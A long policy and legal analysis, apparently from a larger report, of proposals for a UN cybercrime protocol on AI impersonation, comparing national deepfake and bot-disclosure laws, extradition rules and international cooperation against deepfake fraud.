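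The United States thinks negotiating a protocol now is premature. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*, it argues that nobody has tested the convention in practice, so states should first decide whether they need a protocol at all. This is a reasonable argument, though the United States hasn't signed the convention. Americans disagree about whether to sign. Critics think signing would make the country complicit in a treaty with weak human rights protections, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, while supporters fear that staying out means giving up influence over the text.

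Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador want the work to go ahead within limits. Brazil has raised the issue of online violence against women and children but opposes including offences on which states don't sufficiently agree. Ecuador suggested a structure covering new offences, digital evidence, cooperation with companies, proportionality and human rights. In its submission, Nigeria supports a limited protocol with safeguards.

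EU governments had a draft position before them in May, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). Anjum and Abdalla report that the EU and its members now want an evidence-based assessment of needs and gaps, and would accept new offences only if they are clearly defined and specific to computers. Britain proposes a two-part test, under which the convention must be insufficient and other international agreements must leave a genuine gap. Norway objects to any offence where technology doesn't materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not in itself justify a new treaty obligation.

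An offence of running undisclosed synthetic personas might do surprisingly well on these tests. The convention doesn't cover the woman's campaign. One person couldn't keep four hundred fake citizens talking without software, so the technology does change the scale. A drafter could also define the conduct fairly precisely, as presenting an AI-run account to the public as a human being. The offence would probably fail Brazil's test, because states don't agree that it should be a crime. An offence covering sexual deepfakes of adults has a better chance, because negotiators could repair an existing definition.

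Anjum and Abdalla think states should show what existing law fails to cover before they create new AI offences. This is a strong objection to the protocol's treatment of fraud, which Article 13 already covers. It is weaker for fake sexual images, where the treaty's wording leaves a clear gap.

### Protection or censorship?

Supporters of a broad protocol argue that ordinary crimes have moved online and do more damage there. The Russian Federation (2024) told the negotiating committee that such offences cause enormous harm, which spreads at enormous speed. In November, Lukyantsev focused mostly on young people, whom recruiters approach through social networks and online games. He also warned that people can manipulate search engines and chatbots to promote convenient versions of events and steer public opinion. In his view, the convention should remove the "grey zones" in which criminal groups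 operate across borders. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said a protocol was needed because terrorists use new technology, according to РАПСИ's *Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности* (2026).

Part of this is plainly right. Online recruitment does cross borders, and police in one country often can't reach a recruiter in another. A convincing fake of a foreign minister announcing a mobilisation could also do real harm anywhere. Ernest Chernukhin, another Russian official and a vice-chair of the negotiating committee, complained in late November that Western bodies were making deepfakes of the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova.

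The objection is that governments would use the same offences against their critics. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* distinguishes attacks on computers and data, which states define similarly, from offences over what people publish. National definitions of extremism and unlawful speech differ so widely that a common offence invites political misuse.

Suppose a satirist from country B lives in exile in country C and publishes an AI-generated video in which B's interior minister sings about taking bribes. B charges the satirist with malicious use of AI and asks C to extradite him. At present, C's law probably has no matching crime, so the request would fail. If both countries had joined a protocol containing Ilyichev's offence, dual criminality would be much easier to establish, and the crime would presumably be extraditable between them. C's police might also have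 to help B obtain the satirist's emails and payment records.

C could still refuse. The convention does not require a state to extradite or assist if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request was made to punish someone for his political opinions. Under Article 6, nothing in the treaty permits suppressing free expression. Iran, with support from Russia and others, tried to delete that clause and another safeguard, and each time more than 100 countries voted against it, according to Meduza. A court in a country that takes asylum seriously would have enough legal basis to protect the satirist.

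The danger is greater if C doesn't want to protect him, either because it has satirists of its own or because it values good relations with B. It is greater still inside B, where no extradition takes place and the government could tell its judges that an international treaty requires the law. The existing convention's evidence rules already create some of this risk. Rodriguez, a critic quoted by SC Media, points out that in many jurisdictions, crimes with a four-year sentence include peaceful speech, protest and journalism.

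Just Security's analysis is openly hostile to Moscow and argues that Russia promoted the convention to spread state control over information, not to catch criminals. Russia's proposals support that argument, though motives are hard to prove. A government interested mainly in fraud would not have needed to push for extremism offences or side with Iran against the safeguards. Russia also has a record of running such operations itself. The Global Network Initiative wants the protocol to strengthen human rights protections and add no further offences. Some of its members are technology companies that would bear the liability China proposes, so its advice is not entirely disinterested.

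An offence confined to undisclosed synthetic personas would avoid the worst of this problem, because a judge would only have to decide whether the speaker existed, not whether a statement was true or extremist. But it would still create a smaller version of the problem, because a dissident in B may use an invented face and an AI-generated voice to avoid arrest. A treaty could exempt people who use a persona to conceal their identity from persecutors, but B's government would be unlikely to agree that she is one of them.

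### The Budapest Convention

The Hanoi Convention copies the main offences, investigative powers and cooperation rules of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened that treaty for signature in 2001. Russia was then a member of the Council and helped prepare the treaty, but never joined it, objecting that an article on cross-border access to data threatened its sovereignty. Just Security considers this objection a pretext and thinks Russia had little interest in effective cooperation.

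The Budapest Convention began as a regional treaty but has spread well beyond Europe. The Council of the European Union counted 80 parties in July 2025, and by August 2026 the convention had 82, including the United States, Canada, Israel, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines. Russia's campaign for a rival treaty seems to have helped, since interest in joining rose sharply after the UN negotiations began in 2022.

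Countries outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only by invitation, whereas any state may join the Hanoi Convention. The invitation rule lets members keep out a government that they expect to misuse the treaty, but it also limits the treaty's reach. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision determining the criteria and the procedure* suggested common criteria for how the EU should respond to new requests to join the Budapest Convention. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission signs United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on behalf of EU*, the EU said it signed the Hanoi Convention because it makes cooperation possible with the 115 UN members outside the Budapest system.

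Because the members trust one another, they have been able to go further on evidence. A second protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, provides newer tools for obtaining electronic evidence across borders, which the Hanoi Convention lacks. These tools matter more for the voice fraud than any new offence would, because the law already covers the crime and B's difficulty is getting the logs.

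The Budapest states have been almost as cautious about content as the UN. A Council of Europe comparison shows that they put racism and xenophobia in a separate first protocol, much as the 1929 conference had done with political forgers. The Hanoi Convention took its forgery and fraud offences from the Budapest Convention, so neither treaty covers a persona that takes no money. The Budapest members could try to close this gap with a third protocol, and would find it easier to agree on safeguards without Russia. But the protocol would not cover a woman running her four hundred fake citizens from St Petersburg.

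## National disclosure and deepfake laws: is there a shared crime?

Countries already had similar laws on forged currency when delegates met at Geneva in 1929. A treaty on AI impersonation would start with much less agreement among national laws. Many governments now regulate chatbots or deepfakes, but often only by requiring a label and fining companies that omit it. An offense punished only by a fine would not support extradition, which requires conduct that both countries punish with prison.

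### Europe's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the broadest disclosure rule in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists four duties under it. Three bear on impersonation, and the fourth covers emotion recognition and biometric systems. Companies that provide interactive systems, such as chatbots, must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Companies whose systems generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in machine-readable form. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, and a similar rule covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

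These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one short postponement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that July. The amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator's page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms that chatbot disclosure and deepfake labelling were not delayed.

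The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For small companies, the Act sets the limit at whichever is lower. A regulator doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, though intent can affect the size of the fine. National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce the rules. Most member states were likely to miss the August deadline for setting up these authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (July 2026).

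The Act's disclosure duty appears to cover synthetic personas, but it may not bind everyone who runs them. The Commission's draft guidelines counted social media bots among the interactive systems that must be identified as AI, according to the blog ravinote (2026). SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that this duty falls on the provider who designs the system, not on the person who runs it. Someone who buys access to a general language model and builds the bots himself may count as their provider. It is less clear whether someone who buys a finished product and removes the disclosure would also count.

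The deepfake rule does bind users, but it may not cover invented people. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appears authentic. A clone of a minister's voice qualifies. A portrait of a pensioner who never existed resembles nobody in particular, so a lawyer could argue that it needs no label under this rule. The pensioner's posts about taxes might still need a label as text on a matter of public interest, unless a human reviewed them and someone took editorial responsibility.

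Private use is exempt from labelling, but the draft guidelines limited that exemption. heise online's *AI Transparency* reports that an AI-generated Christmas card sent to friends needs no label, but privately made content that can influence political opinion needs one once it is on a social platform. This reading would extend the labelling duty to amateur propagandists. The final guidelines, like the draft, are not binding, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes, so courts may read the exemption more broadly.

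### Labels in Asia, bots in California

China also relies on labels. Its measures on AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require AI services to attach visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for unlabelled AI content, and people who post AI content must declare it. The measures forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, but they contain no fines and leave punishment to other laws. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), the Chinese rules aim to reduce the risk that users confuse synthetic content with the real thing.

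South Korea has a disclosure law and a much tougher election law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label realistic output. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. The election law makes it a crime to campaign with realistic AI-generated sound, images or video during the 90 days before a vote, even if the material is labelled. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

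The Korean election offence can apply whether or not a fake copies a real person. A video of an invented grandmother praising a candidate can break the law, as can a fake video of the candidate's rival. The offence is one of the few criminal laws that clearly cover a synthetic persona, though it applies only during campaigns and only if the persona has a face or a voice.

The United States has no general federal law on AI disclosure. Its main criminal statute on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, bans knowingly publishing real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the person shown is an adult. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

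California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closer to what Harari proposed. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. But the law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. It may therefore be lawful to conceal that a bot is artificial while using it to give accurate reasons to vote for a candidate. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state enforces it through its unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

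### Denmark's bill on faces and voices

On 8 October 2026 the Danish culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe had seen one of her own photographs turned into a video in which she appeared to speak. She hopes the law will take effect at the new year. The earlier planned dates were 31 March and then 1 July 2026.

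The bill's main purpose is to get platforms to remove the imitations quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, so once Denmark makes an imitation illegal, its victim can report it under the Act. In its 2025 agreement on the plan, *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn*, the Danish Ministry of Culture ruled out fines and prison for people who spread the imitations. Victims may be able to claim compensation, and regulators can fine platforms that ignore reports.

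An earlier version of the bill, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, excluded the new right from the Act's list of crimes. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* points out that victims would have to bring their own civil cases. The draft protected foreigners' faces and voices on the same terms as Danes', much as the 1929 convention did for foreign currency. But the rules apply only in Denmark, so a video that is no longer available there can still be seen in Sweden.

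The draft exempted satire and social criticism unless they contained misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill. Stampe concedes the line will be hard to draw and wants courts to decide when satire is only an excuse.

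According to COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, the European Commission worried that a deepfake with the label required by the AI Act might no longer confuse anyone, and so might fall outside the Danish protection. The person depicted would then have no remedy, even though she never agreed to the copy. Disclosure and consent therefore need separate rules, because a label protects the audience but does not stop an advertisement from using a woman's face without her consent.

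An invented person has no appearance or voice of her own to protect, so the Danish bill does nothing about synthetic personas.

### The laws compared

The Danish row combines the 2025 agreement with the earlier draft.

| Law | Duty | Who bears it | Intent required | Type of breach | Maximum penalty | Police, security and military exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark AI output; disclose deepfakes and some text | Providers and professional users | No | Administrative | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Systems authorised by law for fighting crime; all purely military, defence and national security systems |
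| China's labelling measures | Put visible and hidden labels on AI content | AI services, platforms and people who post | No, except for maliciously removing labels | Mainly administrative | None of its own; other laws apply | None stated |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Tell users about generative AI; label its output | AI businesses | No | Administrative | 30 million won | AI used only for defence or national security |
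| South Korea's election law | Don't campaign with realistic AI media in the last 90 days | Everyone | Purpose of campaigning | Crime | 7 years | None stated |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Don't publish intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them | Publishers and platforms | Knowing publication, with intent to harm or actual harm | Crime; administrative for platforms | 2 years for images of adults | Lawful police and intelligence work |
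| California's bot law | Don't use a hidden bot to deceive people over a sale or vote | Whoever uses the bot | Intent to mislead | Civil | $2,500 per violation | None stated |
| Denmark's bill | Don't share realistic imitations without consent | Whoever shares them; platforms must remove them | No | Civil; administrative for platforms | Damages; no fine or prison for sharing | None stated |

The European exemptions are wide. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, so an EU country's intelligence service could run synthetic personas for that purpose without breaching it. Police also use false identities, for example to catch people who groom children online. Few governments would sign a treaty that made this a crime, so an exemption for police work is probably unavoidable. An exemption for national security would weaken the treaty much more, since it would cover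 many of the campaigns that worry other states.

### Where the criminal laws overlap

Sexual deepfakes are the strongest candidate for a shared crime. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared laws on sexual deepfakes of adults for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The maximum prison sentence for distributing them is ten years in Canada, seven in Ireland, six under Australian federal law and two in the Netherlands. EU members have until June 2027 to meet a common minimum standard for criminalising the sharing of such images.

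Countries agree less about sexual deepfakes that nobody has shared. South Korea punishes making one with up to seven years in prison and watching one with up to three. England and Wales have made it a crime to create or request an intimate image without consent, while the US federal offence requires publication or a threat to publish. Some US states also punish creation, with Florida allowing up to five years for generating an altered sexual image and Texas up to one year for producing a sexual deepfake.

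These differences would matter if South Korea asked the United States to extradite a man who had made sexual deepfakes but kept them on his own computer. American courts can consider state as well as federal law when applying the dual criminality rule, so he might be extraditable from Florida but not from a state that punishes only distribution. A South Korean request for someone who had only watched the deepfakes would fail in most countries.

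Fraud is the other widely shared crime. Denmark, for example, can also prosecute identity theft as fraud when the impersonator is after money.

Laws on copying a person's likeness vary much more when the copy involves neither sex nor money. The IPKat's *Deepfakes* observes that prosecutors have mostly handled the serious abuses, especially pornographic ones, while other uses have led to civil cases over personality rights. France is an exception. It is a crime there to share AI-generated images or words of a person without consent unless it is obvious or stated that they are artificial. The penalty is up to two years in prison if they are shared online. Italy's 2025 AI law allows one to five years in prison when such a copy misleads people and causes unjust harm.

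France's offence is close to a crime of undisclosed impersonation, because a clear label defeats the charge. But it also requires that the person impersonated did not consent, so it does not cover invented people.

AI impersonation can be hard to prosecute even when it copies a famous person and targets voters. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate.

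### Is a synthetic persona a crime anywhere?

None of the laws compared here makes it a crime in all circumstances to run an undisclosed synthetic persona, though some countries punish it when it accompanies another harm.

South Korea punished online opinion manipulation before it had a law on election deepfakes. A blogger known as Druking used software and other people's accounts to push up the rankings of comments on news portals around the 2017 presidential election. The courts jailed him for obstructing the portals' business by interfering with their computer systems. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor, for his part in the scheme. Because the legal victims were the portals rather than the voters, a persona that posts opinions without interfering with the rankings would be harder to prosecute under the same law.

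Singapore treats fake accounts as an aggravating factor. Under its 2019 law on online falsehoods, a person who knowingly spreads a false statement that is likely to influence an election can get up to five years in prison. If he uses a bot or an inauthentic account to spread it faster, the maximum rises to ten years, but the prosecution still has to prove that the statement was false.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and misrepresenting one's identity can be part of the offence. Prosecutors must link the conduct to a foreign power, so the offence covers a persona run for a foreign intelligence service but not the same persona run for a local property developer.

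American prosecutors took a more roundabout approach in 2018, when they charged Russians who had posed as invented Americans with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Their theory was that the Russians had obstructed the agencies that monitor foreign campaign spending and foreign agents. A foreign court would struggle to find an equivalent offense, since its country has different agencies enforcing different rules.

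All four countries could punish some users of synthetic personas, but for different reasons. A treaty drafter could not simply combine their laws, because a campaign that violated one country's law might not violate any of the others.

### Why a large fine doesn't lead to extradition

Extradition sends a person to another country to face a criminal trial or serve a prison sentence, so extradition treaties cover only conduct that can lead to imprisonment. Even a €15 million administrative fine under the AI Act gives a foreign government no basis for requesting an arrest, because the fine leads to neither a criminal trial nor a prison sentence. The party fined is also often a company, which cannot be extradited.

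Some crimes are too minor for extradition. The European Convention on Extradition of 1957, which some countries outside Europe have also joined, applies to offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison under the laws of both countries. Many other treaties use a similar threshold.

Canada's ten years for distributing a sexual deepfake easily meet this threshold. The Dutch crime of making a sexual image without consent has a maximum of exactly one year. This would satisfy the European convention but not a treaty that requires more than a year. England's creation offence probably meets neither requirement, because only magistrates can try it and they can usually impose no more than six months for such an offence.

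Inside the EU, the European Arrest Warrant drops the dual criminality check for 32 categories of crime if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison in the requesting state. The categories include forging currency, swindling and computer-related crime, but not impersonation as such. A state could try to classify a persona campaign as computer-related crime, but it would need its own offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

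Evidence is a little easier to obtain from abroad than suspects are to extradite. Some European agreements on mutual legal assistance cover administrative cases that can go on to a criminal court. These agreements might help a regulator obtain an operator's records from a neighbouring country, but they would not let it extradite the operator.

### Five hundred personas and three legal systems

In the month before a South Korean presidential election, a Danish consultant in Copenhagen runs 500 social media bots that pose as South Koreans. A local businessman pays him, and no government is involved. He built the bots himself using a California company's language model. They post text and short videos supporting one candidate, and none discloses that it is artificial.

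South Korea has the strongest case. The videos fall under its election offence on AI media, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years, but the personas that post only text fall outside it. South Korea's election law also restricts campaigning by foreigners, and prosecutors might add obstruction of business if the software manipulated a portal's rankings. The AI Basic Act would add little, because it is aimed at businesses that offer AI products and services, and the consultant offers none.

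Denmark can do much less. Its criminal code punishes people who improperly impersonate someone by using that person's name, image or other information, but the consultant has copied nobody. He has also taken no money by deceit, so the fraud law does not apply. The AI Act covers him as a user based in the EU, and perhaps also as the provider of the bots. If his firm is small and has a turnover of €1 million, the maximum fine for leaving out the disclosure is €30,000. Danish courts often impose fines that regulators would impose elsewhere, so the breach may even count as an offence under Danish law, but it carries no prison sentence.

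The United States can charge almost nothing. The federal law on intimate images is irrelevant, and California's bot law protects people in California. The conspiracy charge that American prosecutors used in 2018 depends on obstructing American agencies, which have no role in a Korean election. The company could be prosecuted only if it had knowingly helped with a crime. It may have duties under the AI Act, but a breach would again lead to a fine. The Act covers providers outside the EU that put their systems on the European market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

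South Korea now asks Denmark to extradite the consultant. Both countries belong to the European extradition convention, which gives them a procedure. The request fails on dual criminality, because Denmark has no crime that matches operating fake personas in a foreign election. South Korea's seven-year maximum makes no difference, since the conduct must also be punishable by at least a year in prison in Denmark.

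The request still fails if one of the 500 uses the name and face of a real professor in Seoul. Denmark has a matching crime for that case, which the draft act describes as identity theft, so the request meets the dual criminality rule. But the maximum sentence is six months, which is below the threshold. The new Danish bill would not help, because it provides no prison sentence.

If a persona falsely accuses the rival candidate of taking bribes, however, South Korea may succeed in having the consultant extradited. Danish law allows up to two years in prison for serious false accusations, and Korean election law also punishes false statements about candidates with prison. The consultant could then be extradited for defaming a real politician, although Denmark could still invoke the political offence exception. The convention would also let Denmark include the charge over the professor's face,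 since both countries punish that conduct with prison.

A Korean court could convict the consultant of lying about a candidate and copying a professor, but it could not add a charge for inventing 500 voters. Under the convention's rule of speciality, South Korea may try an extradited person for an earlier offence only if the extraditing state consents to that charge, at extradition or later, or if the person stays in South Korea after being free to leave.

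## Deepfake fraud across borders: where states do cooperate

South Korea would have had a much stronger case if the consultant in Copenhagen had used his 500 bots to cheat Koreans of their savings. Both countries punish fraud with prison sentences long enough to allow extradition, so it would not matter that Danish law does not cover invented people. Fraud is also the kind of AI impersonation most like counterfeiting money, because nearly every country has victims and so has a reason to help catch the criminals.

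### How much fraud uses AI?

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) puts global fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion, a figure from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that covers all fraud, with or without AI. National authorities record far lower losses. American losses rose from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. The latest British figure is about $3.5 billion, and Singapore's is $721 million for 2025, down from the year before. Together these come to under a twentieth of the global estimate. Many victims never go to the police, so the official figures are certainly too low, but nobody knows by how much.

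Interpol gives no separate total for fraud that uses AI. It says such fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than the traditional kind, but the comparison behind this claim measures revenue, not profit, and covers only cryptocurrency scams. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, identified known scammers who had bought AI tools. According to Investment Executive, they took in about $3.2 million per operation, against $719,000 for other scammers. The gangs that bought AI tools may have been larger and better organised to begin with.

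The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports, from the same data, that operations linked to AI received 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89. The AI-linked operations made about 4.5 times as much money from nine times as many payments, so their average payment was probably about half as large. AI seems to have helped these gangs deal with more victims at once, which is plausible because a romance fraud used to need a trained person who could keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's language.

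Police counts of deepfake cases are tiny by comparison. In 2024 Hong Kong's security chief, Chris Tang, told the legislature that the city had seen three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. Such counts probably miss many cases, because a phone call in a cloned voice usually leaves no recording, and the victim may never learn that the voice was AI-generated. INTERPOL has noticed more fake kidnappings, in which criminals send AI-generated pictures of a relative and demand a ransom. INTERPOL (2026) warned in October that synthetic media crime, once a threat mainly to public figures, increasingly targets private citizens.

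### Fifteen transfers in Hong Kong

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video conference with deepfakes of the finance chief and several other colleagues. Police said he felt reassured because they looked and sounded like people he recognised, according to Dezeen. Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports.

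He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. All the money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup said the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems.

People can spot most forged banknotes by looking carefully, but a colleague's face on a screen has no security feature like a watermark to check. A call to the real finance chief on a known number would have exposed the fraud, but the demand for secrecy discouraged making one.

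The police had made no arrests when Dezeen reported on the case in 2024. No arrest, conviction or recovery of money seems to have become public since.

Hong Kong's police have done better against gangs based in their own city. In August 2023 they broke up a group that had used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans, and arrested nine people, including the leader. That case involved only HK$200,000, but in a much larger one police arrested 27 people who worked from an industrial unit and used deepfakes to appear as attractive women in video calls. Lo's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* puts the losses at HK$360 million, considerably more than Arup lost. The police could reach this gang in Hong Kong even though its victims were spread across Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore.

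### Stopping the payment

An earlier report might have saved some of Arup's money. In July 2024 a criminal posing as a supplier emailed a firm in Singapore, which wired $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste. Interpol activated I-GRIP, a system through which police in one country can ask another country to stop a payment. Authorities in Timor-Leste intercepted $39 million. They later arrested seven suspects and recovered another $2 million, bringing the total recovered to about 97% of the money.

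This fraud needed only a false email, but a payment freeze works the same way whatever kind of fake deceived the victim, as long as it happens quickly. Arup's employee made his transfers over a week, so a bank or colleague who questioned the first one could have prevented most of the loss.

Police made more than 1,000 I-GRIP requests a year in 2024 and 2025. INTERPOL doesn't give the share that succeeded, and it calls the Singapore case a record, so the usual result must be worse. Joint operations recover larger sums. Between April and August 2025, 40 countries in Operation HAECHI VI arrested 32,835 people, blocked 68,000 bank accounts and recovered $439 million. The recovered money was about 0.1% of the estimated losses for 2025.

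Interpol also helps police look for suspects. A country can ask it to send all 196 members a red notice, which is a request to find and provisionally arrest someone the country wants extradited. Each member decides whether to act on it. Countries can also send each other less formal alerts called diffusions. Fraud-related notices and diffusions rose by 54% between 2024 and 2025. Interpol treats this as evidence of better cooperation, but it could equally be a sign of more fraud.

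### The central offices of 1929 and their successors

For fraud, police already have most of what the central offices of 1929 provided, and they got it without a treaty on AI.

Interpol's communications system lets national police forces contact one another directly. Fewer countries have a single office for fraud, because responsibility tends to be split among police forces, bank regulators and telephone companies. In March 2026, Interpol issued guidelines for setting up national anti-scam centres and launched a task force, Operation Shadow Storm, to investigate the finances of large fraud operations (INTERPOL, 2026). The guidelines are voluntary, but so were the first central offices for counterfeiting. I-GRIP, Interpol's stop-payment system, can recover victims' money. The old offices could warn shopkeepers about forged notes but couldn't recover their losses.

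The specimen banknotes that the old offices exchanged are much harder to replace. A laboratory that examines a forged €50 note can often tell which press it came from, and a press normally belongs to one gang. But two unconnected gangs can rent the same voice-cloning service, so similarity between fakes is weak evidence that the same gang made them. Interpol reports that ten seconds of someone's voice is enough to clone it, so a police library of real voices would help criminals more than the police.

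The nearest equivalent is Interpol's Project SynthWave, which brings together police and researchers from ten South-East Asian countries, including Cambodia and Myanmar, to write guidelines on detecting synthetic media. The guidelines should help investigators recognise a deepfake, but probably not connect it with a suspect. Payments are more useful for that. A bank account that received money from victims in Manila and Madrid links the two cases, much as a shared printing plate links counterfeit notes, and a wallet that paid for AI tools may lead to the person who used them.

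Companies hold much of the other evidence. The firm behind a voice-cloning service may know who uploaded the sample, and a social media platform can see who else the account approached. The 1929 system had little need for such firms because forged notes eventually reached a bank. Interpol also relies on companies for much of what it says about AI. The ten-second figure comes from the security firm Group-IB. Interpol cites an August 2025 threat report by the AI company Anthropic to show that AI agents can run a scheme from choosing the victims to writing the ransom notes. The scheme in that report involves breaking into computers and extorting money, so it is weak evidence about impersonation.

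Published reports of this kind teach police about methods, but they usually come too late to stop a payment. Companies may tell the police more in private. Interpol wants formal arrangements for banks, technology companies and telephone operators to share information promptly, so presumably many countries still lack them. The European Union requires banks to hand over suspected counterfeit money and penalises those that don't. A similar duty for platforms and AI companies would be more useful against fraud than a new crime, and governments could impose it under national law. A treaty could help by committing governments to impose that duty and to answer each other's requests to freeze payments.

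Interpol also recommends criminalizing the malicious use of AI for impersonation and voice cloning. Existing fraud laws and the Hanoi Convention already cover such use when the aim is to steal money.

### China's request to Thailand

Many online frauds come from scam centres, guarded compounds whose workers cheat people by phone and online. Criminals lure many of the workers with false job offers, then hold them by force. Interpol says the centres involve hundreds of thousands of people, and UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, says at least 300,000. The centres began in South-East Asia and have spread to other regions. Some now use AI-generated images to blackmail victims who refuse to invest. The recent cases against alleged operators mostly concern ordinary online fraud and gambling, but a country trying to extradite a deepfake fraudster would face the same obstacles.

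In August 2022 Thai police arrested She Zhijiang, a Chinese national with a Cambodian passport who had reportedly helped develop a casino city at Shwe Kokko in Myanmar, near the Thai border. China had obtained an Interpol red notice and asked Thailand to arrest him. The two countries handled the case under their 1993 extradition treaty, according to The Nation Thailand's *Appeal Court orders extradition of SHE Zhijiang to China* (2025). He was charged with running illegal casinos, including more than 239 gambling websites. The US Treasury had also sanctioned his companies at Shwe Kokko, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thai court upholds extradition of Chinese gambling kingpin She Zhijiang*.

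She Zhijiang fought the request for more than three years. He argued that parts of Thailand's extradition law were unconstitutional, but the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously against him in October 2025. The Star's *Thailand extradites gambling kingpin She Zhijiang to China* (2025) reports that the Appeal Court confirmed his extradition on 10 November and Thailand sent him to China two days later. This was an ordinary extradition under a treaty, on a specific charge, and judges could have refused it. China did not have to prove that anyone at Shwe Kokko had committed fraud.

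### Two countries that wanted Chen Zhi

Chen Zhi founded the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. In October 2025 American prosecutors accused him of running forced-labour scam compounds across Cambodia that cost victims around the world billions of dollars. Their indictment (US Department of Justice, 2025) lists him as a citizen of China, Cambodia, Vanuatu, St Lucia and Cyprus. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and American prosecutors asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion. The Prince Group rejected the accusations.

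China also wanted Chen, and had spent months on a joint investigation with the Cambodian authorities, according to VnExpress' *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China* (2026). In December a royal decree revoked his Cambodian citizenship, according to Caixin Global's *The Downfall of the Cyber Kingpin* (2026), so extraditing him would no longer mean handing over a Cambodian citizen. Cambodia arrested him and two other Chinese nationals in the first week of January 2026 and sent them to China.

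The legal basis for Chen's extradition is less clear than in She's case. *Cambodia extradites Prince Group's Chen Zhi to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) reports that Cambodia's Interior Ministry cited a Chinese request and "cooperation frameworks" against transnational crime. Chen had already left the country when Cambodia announced his arrest, whereas She contested his extradition in Thailand's courts for three years.

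The decision to send Chen to China has a fairly obvious political explanation. Chen had advised both Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen. DW reported that Hun Manet denied any collusion and told the news agency AFP that the government "did not know that he was the kingpin". Jacob Sims, an expert on transnational crime at Harvard, told The Record that sending Chen to China would keep the details of "broader elite complicity" out of an American courtroom. He thought China also preferred to manage the case itself. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and Sims told the Saudi Gazette that the outcome "effectively shields Chen from US jurisdiction".

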